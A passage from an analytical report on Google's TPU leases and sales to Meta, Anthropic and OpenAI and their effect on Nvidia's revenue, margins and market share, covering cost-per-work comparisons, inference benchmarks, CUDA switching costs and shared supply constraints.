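No similar agreement to buy TPUs has been reported. Meta and Google had not reached one as of February 2026, the date of the last detailed account of the purchase talks. Faisal's history of the companies' dealings includes the 2025 cloud contract, the TPU rental and the two pending deals, but no purchase. Shan and colleagues name Meta among Google's TPU customers without saying whether it rents or buys.

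Meta could still have bought TPUs without an announcement, because Alphabet doesn't name all the buyers of its TPU systems. The 2025 plan was for Meta to install its first TPUs in 2027, so even if it has signed a deal, it might not have received any yet.

The Crux AI lease is a compromise between the two options discussed in 2025. Meta would get TPUs outside Google's cloud, but in buildings that Crux AI operates. The chips would also become available in the same year, 2027. None of the sources say the lease replaces the purchase, and Meta could do both.

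### Why Meta might prefer to lease

Speed is the most obvious reason to lease. Construction delays across the United States have limited how much computing capacity AI companies can get, and Faisal argues that Meta can get it sooner by leasing than by building every data center itself. Other suppliers have little capacity left. CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, has sold most of its capacity through 2027.

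Meta has also been renting GPU capacity from outside companies. In June 2026 it signed deals with the data-center company Crusoe for about 1.6 gigawatts of computing power at sites in Texas and Missouri (Stan, 2026, *Meta signs new AI computing deals with data-centre firm Crusoe*). That is more than four times the capacity of the planned Crux AI lease.

Leasing also spreads the cost over several years, which helps a company that is already selling stock to pay for infrastructure. By Patel and colleagues' estimate of a cluster's useful life, a five-year lease would commit Meta to paying for the chips for about as long as they are worth running. Leasing would therefore mainly give Meta flexibility over the building, which it could leave well before the investment in it had paid off.

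Meta may not need all of this capacity itself. Its executives have considered starting a cloud business that would rent spare computing power to other companies. When that plan became known earlier in 2026, investors worried that it was a sign of too much AI capacity. 财联社 reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, denied there was too much and said demand was so strong that renting capacity out was more profitable. If Meta does rent out capacity, its leases will be weaker evidence of how much of its own work it wants to run on TPUs. It would also lose money if rental prices fell while it was still paying Crux AI and Google at the old rates.

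Basile and colleagues, speaking with van Greunen at a PyTorch conference in 2026, argued that training and inference need different kinds of hardware and that "mixed fleets are the new standard." Google's engineers had an obvious interest in saying so, but Meta's orders from Nvidia, AMD and Google do amount to a mixed fleet.

Meta's own chip, MTIA (the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator), was supposed to be part of that mix too. In February 2026 SiliconANGLE reported that Meta had last updated it in 2024 and was developing a new version with the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The new chip was reportedly designed mainly for training, which the first generation did poorly, but technical problems seemed to have delayed it. TPUs could do that training in the meantime. If the new MTIA works well, Meta can use it without paying Google's or Nvidia's profit margin, but under a five-year lease it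 would still be paying for TPUs into the 2030s.

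## What TPU sales mean for Nvidia's dominance

Nvidia sells more AI chips than anyone else, charges about four times what they cost to make, and has customers who would find it hard to switch. A year after the news of Meta's talks with Google, Nvidia's sales had doubled and its profit margin had risen slightly. Competition from TPUs is easier to see in the money Nvidia now offers its customers and in the number of large companies that use both kinds of chip.

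### Sales and market share

Nvidia's quarterly revenue was $57.0 billion when the talks became public. For the quarter that ended October 25, 2026, it was $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Data centers brought in about 93% of that revenue, and net income was $65.3 billion.

This growth has raised the target that some Google Cloud leaders had in mind for TPU sales, which was 10% of Nvidia's annual revenue. Nvidia's quarterly revenue works out to about $228 billion a year at the 2025 rate and about $463 billion at the 2026 rate, so 10% has risen from about $23 billion to about $46 billion.

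Google's own TPU system sales are probably well short of both figures. Even at about $3.1 billion a quarter, the higher estimate given earlier, they would come to $12 billion a year, less than 3% of Nvidia's revenue. But this excludes the TPUs Google rents to customers and the systems Broadcom supplies directly. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's share prospectus lists $161.2 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom. That averages $32 billion a year from one customer, so TPUs could reach the 10% mark even if most of the money didn't appear in Google's accounts.

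Revenue also misses the TPUs that Google keeps for itself. The research organization Epoch AI therefore compares chips by computing power. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains, it divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number for Nvidia's H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. An Ironwood TPU counts as about 2.3 H100s. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* uses the same unit for the last quarter of 2025:

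| Chip designer | Computing power shipped (H100-equivalents) | Share of these five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Such estimates are rough. Most of Epoch AI's own 90% ranges span a factor of two, and real programs never reach a chip's theoretical speed.

In 2025 an unnamed expert told Third Bridge, which interviews industry specialists for investors, that Google kept 75% to 80% of its TPU capacity for itself and offered 10% to 20% to outsiders. If Google divided the chips shipped that quarter the same way, its customers got only about 2% to 4% of the computing power in the table.

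TPU production has grown quickly since then. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their total computing power doubled because more of them were newer, faster models. Nvidia's revenue grew 20% in its latest quarter, so Google probably gained share over the summer. The change over the whole year is less clear because Nvidia's sales doubled too.

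Nvidia has become less reliant on the giant technology companies that can afford to develop or adopt other chips. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle provided about half of Nvidia's flagship AI chip revenue from 2023 to 2025. In the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), the largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-center products, about 70% more than a year earlier. Neoclouds, industrial companies and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier.

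### The cost of computing on TPUs

A chip's price is only part of what it costs to use. Total cost of ownership also includes electricity, the building, the network and financing, spread over the chip's life. To compare two chips, a buyer also has to know how much work each one does:

cost per unit of work = hourly cost ÷ (peak speed × utilization)

Utilization is the share of the peak speed that a real program achieves.

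In 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that Google's Ironwood TPU cost the company 44% less per hour than Nvidia's GB200 and had only about 10% less peak speed. Google pays Broadcom a large margin on the chip, but Nvidia's customers pay Nvidia's margin on nearly the whole server. Outside customers also pay Google's margin, but Patel and colleagues still put Anthropic's rental price at $1.60 per TPU-hour, about 41% below the hourly cost of Nvidia's newer GB300.

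They then assumed that Anthropic would reach 40% utilization in training on TPUs, against 30% on the GB300, which made each unit of work 52% cheaper on TPUs. At 19% utilization, the TPU would have no cost advantage. If both chips ran at 30%, then, the saving would be about 37%. Most of the estimated saving comes from the TPU's lower price, and the rest depends on Anthropic's engineers reaching unusually high utilization. One reason to expect this, according to Patel and colleagues, is that Nvidia advertises peak speeds its chips can't sustain. Even in tests designed to maximize speed, its Blackwell chips reached less than 80% of the advertised figure.

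Other customers might save much less. Anthropic's price was at the low end of what Patel and colleagues had heard. In a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, an older TPU, the v6e, delivered one-fifth the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GPUs. Patel and colleagues object that the test used immature software and a list price of $2.70 an hour, which no large customer pays. But a small customer might well pay that price and use the same software.

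### OpenAI's supposed 30% saving

Patel and colleagues also claim that OpenAI had saved about 30% on all its Nvidia computing before it installed any TPUs. In their view, Nvidia wanted to keep OpenAI as a customer but feared that cutting prices would lower its margins and alarm investors, so it offered to invest in OpenAI instead. They get the 30% by counting that investment as a discount on the chips.

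But Nvidia gets shares in return for its money. If OpenAI buys $100 of chips and Nvidia buys $30 of OpenAI's shares, OpenAI needs only $70 from elsewhere, but its other owners have given up a stake worth $30. OpenAI saves money only if Nvidia pays more than the shares are worth, or if OpenAI could not have raised the $30 as cheaply from someone else. Either is possible for a company that needs so much capital, but the real saving would probably be much less than 30%.

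It is also hard to know how much TPUs influenced Nvidia's offer. The timing is consistent with some influence. Parekh writes that OpenAI began renting TPUs through Google Cloud in 2025, that a new deal with Nvidia followed, and that OpenAI then said it had no current plans to use TPUs. This conflicts with Patel and colleagues' statement that OpenAI had not deployed any TPUs, unless the rental was only a trial. But OpenAI was also making deals with AMD and Broadcom, so Nvidia would have had reason to offer better terms even without Google.

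### Inference tests in 2026

SemiAnalysis has since measured how TPUs perform with software available to outsiders. In *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) ran Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion parameters, on Ironwood and on Nvidia's B200 and B300, using 8-bit numbers on all three chips. They measured speed in tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

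| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens when each user gets 100 tokens a second | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Tokens per second per chip when each user gets 20 a second | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token at that slower setting | 5.41 seconds | 3.75 seconds | 2.40 seconds |

At the slower setting, Ironwood produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. Only about 5 percentage points of that came from speed. The rest came from SemiAnalysis's estimates of what each chip costs to own, so the result is only as reliable as those estimates. They imply about $1.21 an hour for a customer that buys its TPUs, below the $1.60 estimated for Anthropic's rented ones. The comparison therefore applies better to a buyer than to Meta, which has reportedly only rented TPUs.

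The test also suited TPUs in other ways. Google chose Qwen3.5 as the first model to support, and its engineers had tuned the software for it. Nvidia's GPUs can run faster, with some loss of quality, by using 4-bit numbers, which Ironwood has no built-in support for. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs, also offered about 30% better performance per dollar than Ironwood at medium response times by processing prompts on one group of chips and generating answers on another. Google's software for outside customers doesn't yet handle this method well. Ibarra and colleagues expect Google to fix this, and its next inference chip, the TPU 8i, to compete with Nvidia's Rubin because it supports 4-bit numbers.

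### Nvidia's profit margins

Nvidia reported that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, rose from 73.4% in the quarter before the Meta story to 74.8% a year later. The margin should have fallen if TPUs had forced Nvidia to cut its prices. A 30% price cut for every customer would have reduced it to about 64%, so most customers got far less than the saving claimed for OpenAI.

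Nvidia expects a margin of 71% to 72% in the next quarter. A price cut of 10% to 13% would lower the margin to that level, but so would an 11% to 15% increase in the cost of making each system. Higher costs seem at least as likely, since Nvidia is starting large-scale production of its complex Rubin systems.

Gross margin is an incomplete test of how hard Nvidia is competing, because it generally doesn't reflect Nvidia's investments in customers or the risk it takes by guaranteeing their debts. Nvidia could be competing harder in those ways without changing its list prices.

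### The cost of leaving CUDA

A company can't benefit from cheaper computing on TPUs unless its programs run on them. Developers who move to TPUs have to rewrite their CUDA code, learn what slows down a different chip, and sometimes adopt a new framework, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google TPUs garner attention as AI chip alternative*. Some of Meta's research teams used TPUs from 2020 to 2023 through the older PyTorch/XLA software, but few others adopted it, and Patel and colleagues say Meta's leaders canceled the contracts in 2023.

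Even with TorchTPU, developers need TPU versions of the small programs, called kernels, that do the heaviest calculations. Ibarra and colleagues say that preparing Qwen3.5 and the software around it took hundreds of engineering hours. For example, each of the model's attention layers stores information about earlier text in only two blocks, which don't divide evenly among eight devices. Engineers added a mode that gives each device its own share of users' requests, with both blocks for each request, instead of splitting every request across the devices.

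Hundreds of hours can be less than one engineer's working year, which is trivial for Meta, but a company that rents a few dozen chips might never save enough to justify the work. CUDA therefore protects Nvidia much better among small customers than among the few companies that buy the most chips.

New open models also tend to run on Nvidia's chips first. Ibarra and colleagues say that vLLM and SGLang, the two main open inference engines, focus on supporting Nvidia's chips on the day a model is released. Nvidia has also agreed to acquire Hugging Face, where many developers share these models, which could give it more influence over what those developers use.

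### Neoclouds and Nvidia's money

In spring 2026, executives at three neoclouds, Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave, told The Information that they had no plans to adopt TPUs soon. Marc Boroditsky, Nebius's chief revenue officer, said 99% of demand at his company was for Nvidia's GPUs, and that the few customers who asked about TPUs were often former Google employees. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said that even if Nvidia's share of demand fell from 99% to 90%, it would still be hard not to focus on GPUs.

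The 99% figure is a poor measure of the whole market because Nebius rents out Nvidia's chips, and customers who want TPUs have little reason to contact it when they can go straight to Google Cloud. The largest TPU users also negotiate with Google directly. The figure does suggest that ordinary AI companies were not looking for TPUs, at least before Google released TorchTPU. Boroditsky himself expected customers to use a wider range of chips eventually, as happened with general-purpose processors.

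TrendForce's *Google TPU Push Reportedly Meets Cautious Early Adoption from AI Infrastructure Providers* gives details of these companies' financial ties to Nvidia:

- Nvidia invested $2 billion in CoreWeave in January 2026 and another $2 billion in Nebius under a partnership announced in March.
- It took part in a $480 million funding round for Lambda in 2025.
- It agreed to pay Lambda $1.5 billion over four years to rent back about 18,000 GPUs.

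Through the last of these, Nvidia buys from its own customer. Patel and colleagues add that neoclouds worry about their place in line for Nvidia's newest chips, which may matter more to them than the investments because they need Rubin systems to rent out.

In August 2026, according to Parekh, Nvidia agreed to provide more than $100 billion of credit support for an OpenAI data center in Ohio that will use only Nvidia's chips. That is over twice the $48 billion of data-center backstops that Alphabet had signed by the end of September. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that OpenAI had committed to spend roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030.

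Two months later, OpenAI was nonetheless reportedly planning to buy TPUs, and it had advertised for an engineer to lead efforts to make its models run well on them, for both training and inference. Nvidia's support evidently secured a very large order without making OpenAI an exclusive customer. Because of that support, some of Nvidia's future revenue also depends on its willingness to bear OpenAI's risk.

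### Lost sales or a shortage of chips

Long-term commitments are the best evidence that TPUs are taking business from Nvidia. Parekh calculates that about $400 billion of Anthropic's nearly $800 billion in computing commitments involves Google's chips. That figure overstates the firm orders, since it includes $114.5 billion of Google Cloud services that may not all be TPUs and at least $125 billion that Anthropic only estimates it could spend. But the $161.2 billion of leases through Broadcom is all for TPU systems, and without TPUs Anthropic would have needed many more chips from Nvidia or Amazon. Oracle, which has long rented out Nvidia's GPUs, is also buying the TPUs that it plans to offer.

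Nvidia's results support the view that customers want more chips than Nvidia and Google together can supply. If Nvidia can sell everything it makes, it doesn't lose a sale when Google sells a TPU to Anthropic or Meta. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) says demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and the biggest TPU users are also among the biggest buyers of GPUs. In *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, Chen (2026) describes Nvidia's dominance as spreading from training to inference, where TPUs seemed most likely to replace GPUs.

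Nvidia also expects to keep growing. It forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, but that quarter has an extra week, so weekly sales would rise only about 4%. It expects revenue to grow about 75% in fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). That would bring annual revenue to more than $600 billion. Parekh cites one analyst's estimate that TPU sales will reach $138 billion in 2028. If both forecasts are right, TPU sales will easily pass the 10% goal, and Nvidia's revenue will still be several times larger.

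The shortage better explains Nvidia's sales up to late 2026, because a company losing many orders would be unlikely to double its revenue and raise its margin. But Anthropic's TPU leases run for five years and could reduce Nvidia's sales later if supply catches up with demand.

### Suppliers that both companies need

Buying TPUs doesn't let a customer avoid most of the shortage, because Google and Nvidia depend on many of the same suppliers. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures both companies' main AI chips. Both companies also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. TSMC does much of the advanced packaging both need to join this memory to the processor.

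Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play* (2026) reports that each Ironwood has 192 gigabytes of HBM3E, a type of high-bandwidth memory. A GB300 has 288 gigabytes, so three Ironwoods use as much as two GB300s. If memory makers can't produce more, each additional TPU leaves less memory for GPUs, so TPUs can reduce Nvidia's sales even during a shortage.

Nvidia has been reserving more supplies, raising its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. This makes it harder for Google and Broadcom to expand, but Nvidia would still have to meet these commitments if demand fell.

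Data-center capacity can also limit chip sales. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told analysts in September that the company could ship "significantly more" but worried about whether customers could install the chips on time, according to Millward's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026). His forecast allowed for both a shortage of data-center sites and uncertain supplies. Nvidia's customers need the same sites and power.

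### Relying on Google instead

A company that moves from GPUs to TPUs depends less on Nvidia and more on Google. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all develop models that compete with Google's Gemini, whereas Nvidia earns nearly all its money from selling hardware. Google also decides how many TPUs to keep for itself, and in a shortage its own AI teams compete with customers for them. The expert who spoke to Third Bridge said Google earned more by using TPUs internally.

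Google controls the TPU's design and much of its software. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues complained that Google had not published the source code of its TPU compiler or of the software that runs the chips, so outside developers struggled to find out why their programs failed. TorchTPU is now open source, but it still relies on Google's compiler. Customers can also rent TPUs from Oracle or Crux AI, but they still depend on Google to design the chips.

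Google has reasons to treat its TPU customers well. It owns part of Anthropic, though Patel and colleagues say it agreed to a 15% limit and no voting rights, and it would lose future TPU orders if it gave its own models priority over customers. Customers can also protect themselves by using several kinds of chip, as Anthropic and Meta do. Even Google uses more than one kind. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds about 25% of all AI computing power sold since 2022, more than any other company, and that TPUs provide only three quarters of it.
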